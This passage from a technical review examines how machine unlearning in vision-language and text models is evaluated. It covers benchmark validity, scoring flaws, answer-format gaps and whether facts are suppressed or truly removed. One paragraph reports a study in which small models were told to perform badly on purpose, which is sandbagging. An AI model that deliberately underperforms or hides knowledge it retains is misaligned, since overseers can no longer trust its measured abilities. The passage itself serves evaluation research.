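| KL minimisation | 2.4% | 3.1% | −0.1% | −0.1% | Inconsistent |

SCRUB doesn't fit its label on this model. On questions that named the concept, its scores fell by 58.5% for the forgotten concepts but rose for the retained ones, so the loss was selective. This drop was larger than under four of the five methods that supposedly remove whole concepts. The label fits better on LLaVA, where SCRUB's scores by name fell by only 15.2%.

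The label "whole concept" is just as misleading for gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and LLMU. Their scores on retained concepts fell about as far as their scores on forgotten ones, which suggests general damage. Gradient difference is the best example of selective loss by both picture and name, but it still lowered Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy on retained concepts from 86.7% to 56.7% by picture and from 85.3% to 68.1% by name.

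Some of the retain scores in GEMMU also overstate how well the methods preserve other knowledge. The retain questions used in training cover the same facts as those in the test, with different wording and photos. Methods that train on the right answers can therefore teach the model facts it didn't know, or a style of answer that scores well. After refusal training, LLaVA correctly filled in 87.8% of the gaps about retained concepts shown by picture, up from 40.4% before unlearning. Measuring damage to other knowledge would require concepts that are in neither training set.

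Unlearning can also damage the link between faces and facts for people the model was meant to remember. Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5-13B forget half of a group of invented people. Accuracy on those people fell from 78.0% to 9.6% by picture and from 76.8% to 35.2% by name. The researchers suspect that unlearning only broke the alignment between image and knowledge. But accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember also fell, from 70.0% to 14.8% by picture and from 76.8% to 29.2% by name. The model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, dropped only from 75.1 to 71.1, so it could still interpret pictures even though it had largely stopped connecting any of these faces to facts.

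Even a selective drop in scores on picture questions doesn't prove that the model has lost the link between the picture and the fact. After refusal training, Qwen correctly filled in only 7.8% of the blanks about forgotten concepts shown in photos, but it answered 65.2% of the multiple-choice questions about them correctly. A model that couldn't connect the photos to the facts would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. The combined score doesn't show this difference because two of its three parts require the model to produce the answer rather than choose it.

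### Choosing an answer and producing one

The difference between formats also appears when the questions give the name, which rules out trouble with recognising the photo. These are the scores for multiple choice and free answers by name:

| Model | Choice, forgotten | Free answer, forgotten | Choice, retained | Free answer, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before unlearning | 86.32 | 59.49 | 85.25 | 59.23 |
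| Qwen, after refusal training | 86.38 | 13.73 | 90.43 | 62.25 |
| LLaVA, before unlearning | 79.89 | 70.47 | 80.00 | 68.81 |
| LLaVA, after negative preference optimisation | 79.34 | 22.83 | 77.93 | 23.45 |

Refusal training left Qwen just as good at multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts but made its free-text answers about them much worse. Its free-text answers about retained concepts did not get worse, so it could still write normally. This is strong evidence of suppression. According to *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), a text-only model should give the listed options almost equal probabilities if a fact is gone, but should still favour the right one if the fact is only hidden.

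Some of the 86.38% is probably guesswork, because a name can reveal the answer. One GEMMU question is which country Berlin Cathedral is in, with Germany among the options. A model that had lost every fact about the cathedral would still get that right. Without a retrained reference, nobody can measure how often this happens. But guessing can't easily explain why the score didn't change at all.

On LLaVA, the free-text answers became equally bad for forgotten and retained concepts, while the multiple-choice answers hardly changed for either. Negative preference optimisation seems to have damaged the model's ability to write answers but left most of the facts in place. Shorter answers, which ROUGE-L penalises, could also explain part of the fall in free-text scores. The fill-in scores show a little selective forgetting, falling from 70.92 to 43.40 for forgotten concepts and from 65.79 to 51.05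 for retained ones.

Text-only models show the same kind of damage. In *RA$^2$* (2026), gradient ascent and gradient difference produced degenerate free text throughout one evaluation. A developer who checks general ability with multiple-choice questions might not notice. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) tests the unlearning of whole narratives. The chosen models' scores on small multiple-choice tests barely moved, but the paper still recommends treating these models as compromises between suppression and collapse.

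Answering in free text is harder than answering a multiple-choice question because there are more alternatives to the correct answer. To reply "Odense" in free text, a model must rank that word above every other way of starting a reply, including the "I" of "I don't know". In a multiple-choice question, it only has to rank Odense above three other cities. Refusal training can therefore change the free-text reply completely without changing how the model ranks the cities.

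Such gaps exist even without unlearning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three text-only models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. *Chronologic* (2026) took poor free answers that models had given to questions about the past and offered them back as wrong options. All the reasoning models could reject their own mistakes.

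Guessing also makes multiple-choice scores less sensitive. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly among four options for the rest, its accuracy $a$ is $k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

*POPS* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on MLLMU-Bench lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5% to 40.2%, a relative fall of 7.6%, and fill-in accuracy from 25.7% to 14.5%, a relative fall of 43.6%. Corrected for guessing, the multiple-choice scores are 24.7% and 20.3%, a relative fall of 18%. Guessing therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference between the formats.

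The same correction makes SCRUB's label look even less suitable. Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy by name fell from 86.3% to 41.2%, so $k$ fell from 82% to 22%. However, the formula assumes random guessing, so it overestimates $k$ when a model can rule out one or two options.

### Scores below chance

A model that knew nothing about the concept in a photo would still choose the right answer about a quarter of the time. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain why Qwen was right only 2.5% of the time after RMU and 3.1% after SCRUB, or why LLaVA chose no correct answers when asked by name after gradient difference.

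Psychologists use such scores to detect people who feign memory loss. As Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, people with a genuine loss score near chance, while people who avoid the right answer score below chance. They have to know the answer to avoid it. The test misses many pretenders because a substantial proportion deliberately answer at random.

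If an unlearned model consistently avoids the right option, the fact can still be recovered. Someone could find Dorte's birthplace by asking the model to rank four cities and taking the last one. Chen and colleagues call this reversible anti-knowledge, and they count a method as successful only if it leaves the right answer neither consistently first nor consistently last.

But a model can also score below chance because some of its replies name no valid option. If a fraction $v$ of the replies name a valid option and the model picks it at random, accuracy is $v/4$. RMU's 2.48% would then mean that about 10% of its replies named a valid option, which a tester could check by counting those replies.

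Unusable replies could plausibly explain RMU's result. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that RMU pushes the activations toward a random vector, which makes the next word nearly independent of the question. A word chosen almost at random from a model's whole vocabulary will rarely be one of the four option letters. SCRUB could more easily make a model avoid the right option, because it rewards predictions that differ from the original model's, and the original model picked the right option 89% of the time.

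*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that gradient ascent on text-only models often produced extreme scores for a few rare or irrelevant words and also lowered the probability of the right answer. Gradient difference also uses gradient ascent, so either effect could explain LLaVA's score of zero.

To tell the two apart, a tester can take as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes this method. The method rules out unusable replies, so a model without the fact should score near 25%, and a model that avoids the right option should score well below that. What the tester compares still matters, because in that study further training restored the unlearned model's accuracy when the researchers compared letters but not when they compared the full text of the options.

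Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on their own model. It chose correctly 5.0% of the time under ordinary scoring and 15.8% when refusals were not allowed, so refusals or other unusable replies accounted for about half of the shortfall from the 25% expected by blind guessing. The 15.8% appears to be 19 out of 120 questions, and blind guessing would give 19 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the model probably still avoided some correct answers. This would help an attacker little, because someone who discarded the model's first choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 28.1% of the time.

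A score near chance doesn't prove that the fact is gone either. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small text-only models to do badly on questions with ten options. None scored significantly below the 10% chance rate in any subject, partly because two largely failed to follow the instruction, while the third shifted toward certain answer letters. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% on economics, compared with 54.6% when answering normally. The model could avoid right answers, but a general instruction to do badly didn't make it do so.

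### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pre-training

Chew and colleagues also compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones, adding the invented facts by fine-tuning. Both LLaVA and Qwen lost the fine-tuned facts faster than the real ones, and the difference was clear with negative preference optimisation. The gap was smaller when they averaged the eight methods that use training, because some caused almost no forgetting and others made the model collapse.

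They argue mathematically that pre-trained facts should be harder to remove. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after pre-training. Let $s_{\text{target}}$ measure how well the model knows the target fact, and $s_{\text{other}}$ how well it knows everything else it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$.

For a fine-tuned fact, the developer can go back to $\theta_0$, which never contained it. This preserves the original model's abilities but deletes everything else learned in fine-tuning. In FIUBench, where the model should forget 20 invented people, going back would also delete the other 380.

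For a pre-trained fact, $\theta_0$ already contains the target, and its score has to fall by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0)-\tau$. The proof makes three assumptions about changes to the weights near $\theta_0$:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so the weights must move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$.
- The model is already nearly as good as it can be on other knowledge, so a small move can improve that score at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance.
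- Every move, in any direction, also carries a penalty on other knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$, where $\mu$ is positive.

The loss of other knowledge is therefore at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$. The penalty grows with the square of the distance and the possible gain only in proportion to it, so a long enough move must do harm. Let $d_0=\gamma/K$ be the shortest move that could achieve forgetting. If $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\mu d_0/2$, that move is already long enough to do harm, and $s_{\text{other}}$ must fall by at least

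$$d_0\left(\frac{\mu d_0}{2}-\varepsilon_0\right),$$

which is greater than zero.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. This assumption expresses the idea that pre-trained facts are entangled with other knowledge, which is close to what the argument is supposed to show. It also rules out weight changes that remove one fact and hardly affect anything else, though such changes may well exist in a model with billions of weights. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and present the result as conditional.

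Kawakami and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B's MMBench score fell by at most about 10% when the model was made to forget invented people, but by more than 90% when it was made to forget celebrities it knew from pre-training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they describe using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the invented people but not for the celebrities. The larger drop may come partly from changing many more weights.

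Better evidence that pre-trained facts survive comes from text-only models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama 3 8B forget a collection of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. For pre-trained facts, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. For birth years of invented people, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, it restored less than 35% when the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy. When the method was RMU, most of the birth years came back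 too.

The fine-tuned facts may disappear quickly because any new training tends to overwrite them, rather than because of the unlearning method. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, points out that recently fine-tuned facts are prone to this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting. A simple control would be to train the model on unrelated material for the same number of steps and count how many of the invented facts it loses.

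The best method may also depend on whether the model learned the fact in pre-training or fine-tuning. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared ordinary unlearning with knowledge editing, which rewrites a chosen fact in the weights. The unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned facts and the editing methods on pre-trained ones.

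## Checks on the test itself: was the fact learned, and is the answer scored correctly

A model that never learned where Dorte Vinkel was born will fail every question about her birthplace, so any unlearning method will look perfect. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) ran into this problem in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, applied four unlearning methods and searched each reply for the correct answer. In the run they report in detail, all four unlearned models scored 0% on the forget set but only 2% on the retain set, so the model had probably learned almost nothing before unlearning. On another benchmark, all four scored 100% on both sets, which means either that unlearning had done nothing or that the scoring accepted almost any reply.

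A later version of the study, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, begins with checks on the test and then compares 234 unlearned models. Khan and colleagues set three conditions for interpreting a score:

- The model has learned the forget-set facts, and the retain set contains no copies of them.
- The scorer tells right answers from wrong ones.
- The code does what the researchers intended.

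They found that all three can fail without any error message.

### How much there is to forget

Let $FA$ be forget accuracy, the share of forget-set questions that a model answers correctly. $M$ is the fine-tuned model before unlearning, and $M^*$ is the retrained reference. The check on learning uses the gap between them:

$$\text{gap} = FA(M) - FA(M^*).$$

On MLLMU-Bench, the fine-tuned model answered 18.9% of the questions correctly and the reference answered 6.2%. The 12.7-point gap is too small to pass the check. The model got about four fifths of the questions wrong even before unlearning, so later probes of those facts can't show whether unlearning removed or only suppressed them.

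The gap was not much larger, at 15 to 21 points, in the settings that Khan and colleagues went on to analyse. A small gap can have two causes. On MLLMU-Bench, the model had learned little. On MMBench, LLaVA answered 99% of the forget-set questions correctly, but the reference could work out most of the answers too, so only about 18 of the 100 questions there can be used to measure forgetting. A tester should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

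The models in other MLLMU-Bench studies learned more, though far from everything. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models, which then answered between 49% and 62% of the forget set's multiple-choice questions correctly. Corrected for blind guessing among four options, these scores mean the models knew roughly a third to a half of the answers. Weak learning may also be one reason rankings of unlearning methods change between benchmarks. MANU beat gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, but Chew and colleagues found the reverse with facts from pre-training.

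Copies of forget-set questions in the retain set cause a different error. Khan and colleagues found that half the forget-set questions in MMBench had duplicates in the retain set. A reference trained on the retain set learns those answers from the copies, which shrinks the gap. Unlearning methods that also train on the retain set reinforce the answers they are meant to delete. A good method can then look like a failure, and a model that still gives the answer can look no worse than the reference. Khan and colleagues recommend removing the duplicates before unlearning. A second document with Dorte's address would instead belong in the forget set.

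### Facts that never went in

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, argue that models trained on the standard benchmarks of invented people often fail to learn the facts in the first place. They gave fine-tuned models a photo and the opening "The name of the person in the image is", then measured the average probability of each word piece in the correct name. The average was 4.25% for a model trained on FIUBench, 9.76% for one trained on MLLMU-Bench, and 33.65% for one trained on ReMem, the benchmark they built to fix this problem. If each word piece in a four-piece name had the average probability, the probability of the full name would be about 3 in a million for FIUBench, 1 in 11,000 for MLLMU-Bench and 1 in 78 for ReMem.

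The result for FIUBench conflicts with Ma and colleagues' own check, in which GPT-4o mini graded their fine-tuned models above 80 out of 100. The probability test covers only names, which could explain part of the difference. But Kwon and colleagues also got poor answers from their own models on the benchmark's questions, so the two teams probably trained their models differently. Whether a model learns the facts depends on the training run as well as the data, so a tester has to check each time.

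Kwon and colleagues blame two features of the benchmarks, one of which is too little repetition. When they trained models on 20 to 200 questions about a single invented person, the models gave more exact details as the number of questions grew. Beyond 160 questions, the models became less certain of the right answers, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

The other is that most questions show a photo without a name, so the model has to learn to recognise the face and recall the fact at the same time. A question such as "Given that this is Anika Sharma-Nguyen, what is their address?" still comes with the photo, but the model only has to recall the fact. Models did best on both kinds of question when 70% of the training questions gave the name. This result is weak evidence about recognition, because a model that has learned about only one person can give that person's address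 in reply to any face.

ReMem has 20 invented people, with 100 questions and 100 images for each, and 70% of the questions include the person's name. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact private detail for 13.3% of the questions, presumably by guessing, since the profiles include gender, ethnicity and marital status. After five passes over the data, it did so for 91.5% of the questions, and for 81.3% with new photos and wordings. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 96.4% and 88.0%. *AIM* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, uses ReMem's new photos because scores on MLLMU-Bench's altered photos leave little room to measure forgetting.

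With facts the model has really learned, the differences between unlearning methods become easier to interpret. These are the 7B model's exact-match scores, in percent, on questions that give the name along with the photo, after unlearning four of the 20 people:

| Method | People to forget, training questions | People to forget, new questions | People to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 35.7 | 56.7 |
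| Gradient difference | 28.6 | 41.1 | 74.6 |
| KL minimisation | 27.1 | 33.9 | 56.7 |
| DPO | 42.1 | 50.0 | 71.4 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.8 | 32.1 | 50.5 |

With all five methods, the model forgot selectively, but its answers about the people it should have kept also got much worse. The new questions recovered more of the forgotten facts than the training questions did, even though the new questions had been harder before unlearning. Part of the forgetting was therefore tied to the photos and wordings used in unlearning. The 13B model showed the same pattern with all five methods. There were only about 56 new questions, so a ten-point gap is five or six questions. Without a retrained reference model, it's also unclear how many of the remaining correct answers are guesses. On questions that didn't give the person's name, the pattern was inconsistent.

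Kwon and colleagues also introduce a score called Exposure. They take all $n$ values of a detail that occur in the data, such as every job, and rank them by how probable the model finds each one for the person in the photo:

$$\text{Exposure} = \frac{n - \text{rank of the right answer}}{n-1}\times 100.$$

The score is 100 if the model ranks the right answer first and 0 if it ranks it last. A model that knows nothing would rank the jobs at random and score 50 on average. All the 7B model's scores after unlearning are close to that average, between 50 and 58. Kwon and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but a score near 0 would also reveal the answer, because the right job would consistently come last. They read the score of about 52 after negative preference optimisation as a warning that the method only masks the facts. The exact answers in the table are better evidence that some facts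 remain.

### Scorers that cannot tell right from wrong

Khan and colleagues recommend testing a scorer on answers known to be right, answers known to be wrong and meaningless placebo answers. One lenient scorer gave 0.87 for the right letter in a multiple-choice question and 0.84 for a wrong one. A scorer can fail like this if it only checks whether the reply contains the letter, because "The answer is B" also contains an A, in "answer". A model could lose every fact and still get nearly the same score from such a scorer.

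Scoring by word overlap had a milder version of the same problem. It reduced the gap between what should score high and what should score low from 0.622 to 0.176 (0.452 versus 0.276). *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples of ROUGE-L misjudging text-only models' answers in both directions.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors matter. They trained 30 versions of a small text-only Llama model on facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 versions without those facts, using varied formats and wordings. For each scoring method, they then estimated the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts outscores a randomly chosen model without them. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. ROUGE reached 0.79, so the model without the facts scored higher in about one pair in five. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities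 of true and false answers, reached 0.95.

A language model can grade the answers instead, but it needs clear rules. The judge in *Unlearning That Lasts* accepts "Washington" as the name of the first American president and rejects "George". It also counts a reply that contains the full fact as a leak, even if the reply then contradicts it. That rule suits a privacy test, because someone who reads "Odense, or perhaps Aarhus" has still learned a lot about Dorte.

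Scoring can also make a forgotten fact look as if it has survived. In the earlier version of their study, Khan and colleagues took 24 questions that unlearned models had failed, asked about the same facts in other ways, and counted 23 as recovered. One type of probe is a question containing a wrong answer, such as "Was Dorte Vinkel born in Lima?", and a "no" counts as evidence that the model retains the right answer. This probe succeeded every time. But a model that was never trained on Dorte may also answer "no", because her name doesn't sound Peruvian or because it tends to answer "no". Running the same probe on the retrained reference would show how often it succeeds when the model never learned the fact.

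### Bugs that look like forgetting

Khan and colleagues planted two bugs in their own code to test whether such bugs would be noticeable. Both left the model with no memory of the forget set, but neither produced an error. Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves out the answers when training the model on the questions about Dorte. The run finishes normally, but the model learns nothing about her birthplace, so every unlearning method matches the reference perfectly.

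A bug like this shows up as a gap of about zero before unlearning has begun. The gap would not reveal a mistake in the unlearning step, such as code that saves the edited weights and then tests the original ones. A tester can check for that kind of mistake by seeing whether the model's predictions have changed at all.

### The lowest score is not the best

Khan and colleagues' references still answered 77% to 85% of the forget-set questions correctly, so the target for unlearning is around 80%. The researchers measure the distance from the target with the accuracies on both sets. Writing $RA$ for accuracy on the retain set, and leaving out a constant factor, the distance is

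$$D = |FA - FA(M^*)| + |RA - RA(M^*)|.$$

Suppose the reference scores 80% on the forget set and 90% on the retain set. An unlearned model that scores 84% and 88% has a distance of 4 + 2 = 6 points. A model that scores 35% and 40% has forgotten far more, but its distance is 45 + 50 = 95 points. Ranking the models by forget accuracy alone would put the second one first.

Khan and colleagues ran every method at learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. At the highest rate, many models fell well below the reference on the forget set and also lost much of the retain set. The researchers treat this collapse as a separate regime and call a model healthy if it still answers at least 70% of the retain questions. Of the 234 models, 170 were healthy.

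Across all the models, lower forget accuracy generally went with a larger distance from the reference, but among the healthy ones it went with a smaller distance, because most of them still scored above the reference. The rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) was between 0.37 and 0.77 for the healthy models, depending on whether the researchers set the threshold for healthy at 60%, 70% or 80% of the retain questions. Forget accuracy is part of the distance $D$, so some relationship between them was inevitable. But the change of sign shows that lower forget accuracy is better only until a model's score falls to the reference's, and a tester without a reference can't tell what that score is.

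Dorna and colleagues found the same thing for text-only models. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less of the forget set remains, the reference scored 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97, but its results on privacy attacks were very poor because it had moved so far from the reference. A simplified form of negative preference optimisation ranked first overall and scored 0.32.

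### The same scores from a different model

Measured by accuracy, unlearning mostly worked. Of the 170 healthy models, 132 ended up closer to the reference's two scores than the original model was before unlearning.

Khan and colleagues then compared the models' activations on the forget-set questions. Although unlearning had reproduced the reference's accuracy, it had moved the activations of 159 of the 170 models farther from the reference's than the original model's were. The median model was 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the setting, and the other 11 moved closer by at most 2.2%. A third comparison, of the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, fell between the other two, with 65 models closer to the reference.

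This doesn't mean that 159 models still held the answers. Let $m$ be the original model's activations, $m^*$ the reference's, and $\delta$ the change that unlearning makes. The squared distance to the reference afterwards is

$$\lVert m+\delta-m^*\rVert^2 = \lVert m-m^*\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(m^*-m).$$

Unlearning brings the model closer to the reference only if the last term exceeds $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so the change has to point fairly well toward the reference. With thousands of activations, a change in an arbitrary direction hardly points toward it, so almost any sizeable edit will increase the distance, whether or not it removes the fact. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the edit may explain part of their result.

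A second reference model, trained the same way from a different random seed, would help to interpret the distances. If the two references are as far from each other as an unlearned model is from either, the distance is little evidence about unlearning. Khan and colleagues used one reference seed and list this as a limitation.

Their comparison on fresh questions is easier to interpret. They asked the unlearned models questions not used in training or unlearning, and counted how often each model's answer matched the reference's. Models with lower forget accuracy agreed with the reference less often. This held even among the healthy models, where the correlation between forget accuracy and agreement was between 0.68 and 0.89, so forgetting had side effects on unrelated questions well before the models collapsed.

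### An attack that did not track the distance

Membership inference, the attack that Ma and colleagues used on FIUBench, may not get round these difficulties. Even if it can no longer pick out Dorte's questions as training examples, her data may have left a trace. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the attack's success did not track a model's distance from the reference. In the one setting with a clear relation, the models on which the attack did worst were farther from the reference rather than closer to it.

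The earlier version of their study suggests why. Gradient ascent ranked first of four methods on membership inference but last on activation distance. An update that disrupts a model's confidence on every question also hides the difference between examples it was and wasn't trained on, so the membership inference attack fails whether or not the facts are gone.

Dorna and colleagues report more favourable results, but for models that had not undergone unlearning. Three of their four membership attacks distinguished models trained on the facts from models trained without them at least 92% of the time. With unlearned models, the attacks' results often changed when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no information about the forget set. An attack that detects ordinary training well can therefore still be unreliable for testing unlearning. Khan and colleagues tried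 only one attack, and a stronger one that compares each example across several models might do better.

### The same question with the options in another order

A model can pass a multiple-choice test by learning that the answer to the question about Dorte's birthplace is B, without connecting her to Odense. Moving Odense to another position shows which it learned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a text-only model on ten questions, with the answer options in all 24 possible orders. Before unlearning, the model got 94.6% of the 240 versions right, so it knew the answers and not just their positions. After unlearning, it got 47.5% right, which could mean that about half the facts survived intact or that most had become unreliable.

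Khan and colleagues use a stricter rule that separates these cases. They take the forget-set questions that a model gets wrong in the original order and count an answer as recovered only if the model gets it right in all the other orders they try. A model that is guessing rarely passes with four options, but it passes more often with fewer. They apply the same rule to the reference.

When the researchers reordered the answer options, LLaVA's accuracy on the MMBench forget set fell from 99% to 88%, while the reference model's stayed the same. Much of what LLaVA had memorised was therefore tied to the exact version of the question. The researchers trained a new LLaVA model and a new reference model with each question's options in four orders, using a quarter of the passes so that both models saw each question about as often as before. They left the reversed order out of training so they could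 use it in the test. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Gap, original order | Gap, new order | Recovered by unlearned models | Recovered by reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 18 | 5 | 13 | 26 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 18 | 7 | 23 | 17 |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 20 | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 21 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 18 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
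| LLaVA with shuffled training, MMBench | 15 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| LLaVA with shuffled training, ScienceQA | 16 | 14 | 25 | 6 |

After ordinary training, the unlearned models recovered answers about as often as the references did, so they showed no sign of hidden knowledge. After shuffled training, the gap persisted in the new order, so the model had learned the content of the answers. On ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, the unlearned models then recovered 25% of the answers they had missed, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench the difference was only two points. Khan and colleagues conclude that once a model has memorised the knowledge itself, unlearning can suppress the answer in its original format without removing it.

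The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the reference's percentages come from very few questions. A reference that answers about 80% of 100 questions misses only about 20, so its 6% is probably one question. The unlearned models' rate on ScienceQA hardly changed, from 23% with ordinary training to 25% with shuffled training. The contrast appeared because the reference's rate fell from 17% to 6%, a difference of two or three questions, though such a fall is plausible because a model trained on several orders should answer more consistently.

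The reference and the unlearned model may also miss questions for different reasons. The reference misses those it can't answer from general knowledge. An unlearned model may miss an easy question because unlearning pushed it away from that answer in that order, and then use general knowledge to get it right in the other orders. It would be better to count only the questions the reference fails in every order. If the unlearned model gets those right after a reshuffle, general knowledge is a much less likely explanation.

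The shuffled test used one model and one random seed, and the reordered questions kept the same wording and picture. All the models in the audit belong to the LLaVA family, including the one listed as Qwen, and the researchers trained only small sets of added weights. The questions come from general quizzes, where someone who knows the subject can often infer the answer. Dorte's house number would be much harder to infer, so a reference model should score far lower on it, and hidden knowledge should be easier to detect.

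Chen and colleagues did reorder the options for questions about invented people, after applying their own unlearning method to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's 15.8% accuracy with refusals ruled out was for the original order only. Its accuracy averaged 27.7% over four orders that together put the right answer in each position once. The original order is one of the four, so the other three must have averaged about 32%. The model had learned to avoid the right answer only in the order it was trained on. A retrained reference would be needed to tell whether the 32% includes remembered facts or only good guesses, and the study didn't include one.

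## Models that withhold an answer they still hold

Some unlearning methods leave a model's weights unchanged. If a company only adds a line to the prompt telling the model not to reveal where Dorte Vinkel was born, we know the fact is still in the model. That makes the model a useful control for tests of unlearning. If a test gives it the same result as a model that has forgotten the fact, the test can't detect this kind of suppression, and a good score on it is weak evidence of removal in any other model.

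### Telling a model to forget

*Can VLMs Truly Forget?* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLM-UnBench, a benchmark for models that are instructed to forget something but not trained to forget it. It covers four levels of things to forget: objects such as dogs, whole scenes such as airports, attributes such as colours, and private identities, which here means celebrities and brand logos. Each question shows a photo and normally offers four numbered options.

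There are three levels of probe. A direct probe asks what the photo shows. A negation probe falsely states that it does not show the target and asks for the most likely of the remaining options. A confirmation probe names the target and forbids the correct option. The researchers use these probes in five conditions:

- **Baseline:** the direct question alone.
- **Soft instruction:** the prompt lists everything in the forget set and asks the model to choose a different option if the right answer is on the list.
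- **Medium instruction:** the prompt states that the listed things "have been unlearned" and forbids choosing them.
- **Reverse oracle:** the negation probe.
- **Hard oracle:** the confirmation probe.

Both oracle prompts include the right answer to the question. The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on things it should forget.

| | Baseline | Soft | Medium | Reverse oracle | Hard oracle |
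|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Indoor scenes | 97.7 | 90.7 | 95.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Colours | 48.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 49.0 | 31.3 |
| Celebrities | 95.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 0.7 |
| Logos | 96.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 8.0 |

The model gave one fewer correct answer on 150 photos of celebrities under the soft instruction. With the hard oracle, it gave only one correct answer, but this result doesn't measure recognition, because the prompt names the celebrity and a model could avoid that option without looking at the photo. Tan and colleagues likewise attribute the drop to the model obeying the prompt. Some smaller models seem to have used the name as a hint instead. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct's accuracy on celebrities rose from 70.0% to 89.3%.

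The reverse oracle is better evidence of recognition. The larger Qwen model chose the right celebrity 62.7% of the time even though the prompt had ruled that person out. A model that relied on the prompt and didn't recognise the face would never have chosen that name. However, a model that failed to process the word "not" might have copied the name from the prompt. Repeating the question with an unrelated photo would show how often that happens.

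The scores on retained items also help to distinguish obedience from failed recognition. The soft instruction lowered accuracy to about chance on the colours to be forgotten, as failed recognition would. But accuracy on the other colours rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, probably because the model could now rule out any wrong option on the forbidden list. Losing the ability to recognise some colours would not make a model better at recognising the rest.

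A model can also appear to have forgotten everything without being asked to forget. At baseline, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 28.7% on the celebrities in the forget set and 24.5% on the others. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weak performance in their multiple-choice format. Their scoring code may be part of the cause, because it takes the first digit from 0 to 3 in a reply as the answer, and the model may discuss option 0 before choosing option 2.

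### A filter between the picture and the model

*Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* introduces CAGUL, a method that also keeps the model's weights frozen. It adds two small networks that act on the converted picture before the language model uses it. One, a detector, checks whether the picture belongs to someone in the forget set. If it does, the other network rewrites the pieces of the picture that receive the least attention from the question, 200 of 6,404 in a Llama model with 11 billion weights. The researchers train this second network so that the model refuses questions about the person's health and criminal record but still answers other questions about the same person.

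When random noise replaced the trained changes in the same parts of the picture, the model still gave 37.8% of the private keywords, compared with 39.7% when nothing was altered. So the trained changes don't work by hiding the face, and seem to act more like an instruction to refuse.

The evaluation used FIUBench, with the private records of 40 invented people as the forget set. It measured the private keywords in replies to the original and reworded questions. It also measured the membership score, which should be low for a model that never trained on the answers.

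| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 39.7 | 24.6 | 43.3 |
| Llama, retrained reference | 15.8 | 11.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama with CAGUL | 1.7 | 0.4 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, before unlearning | 56.9 | 45.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, retrained reference | 14.5 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
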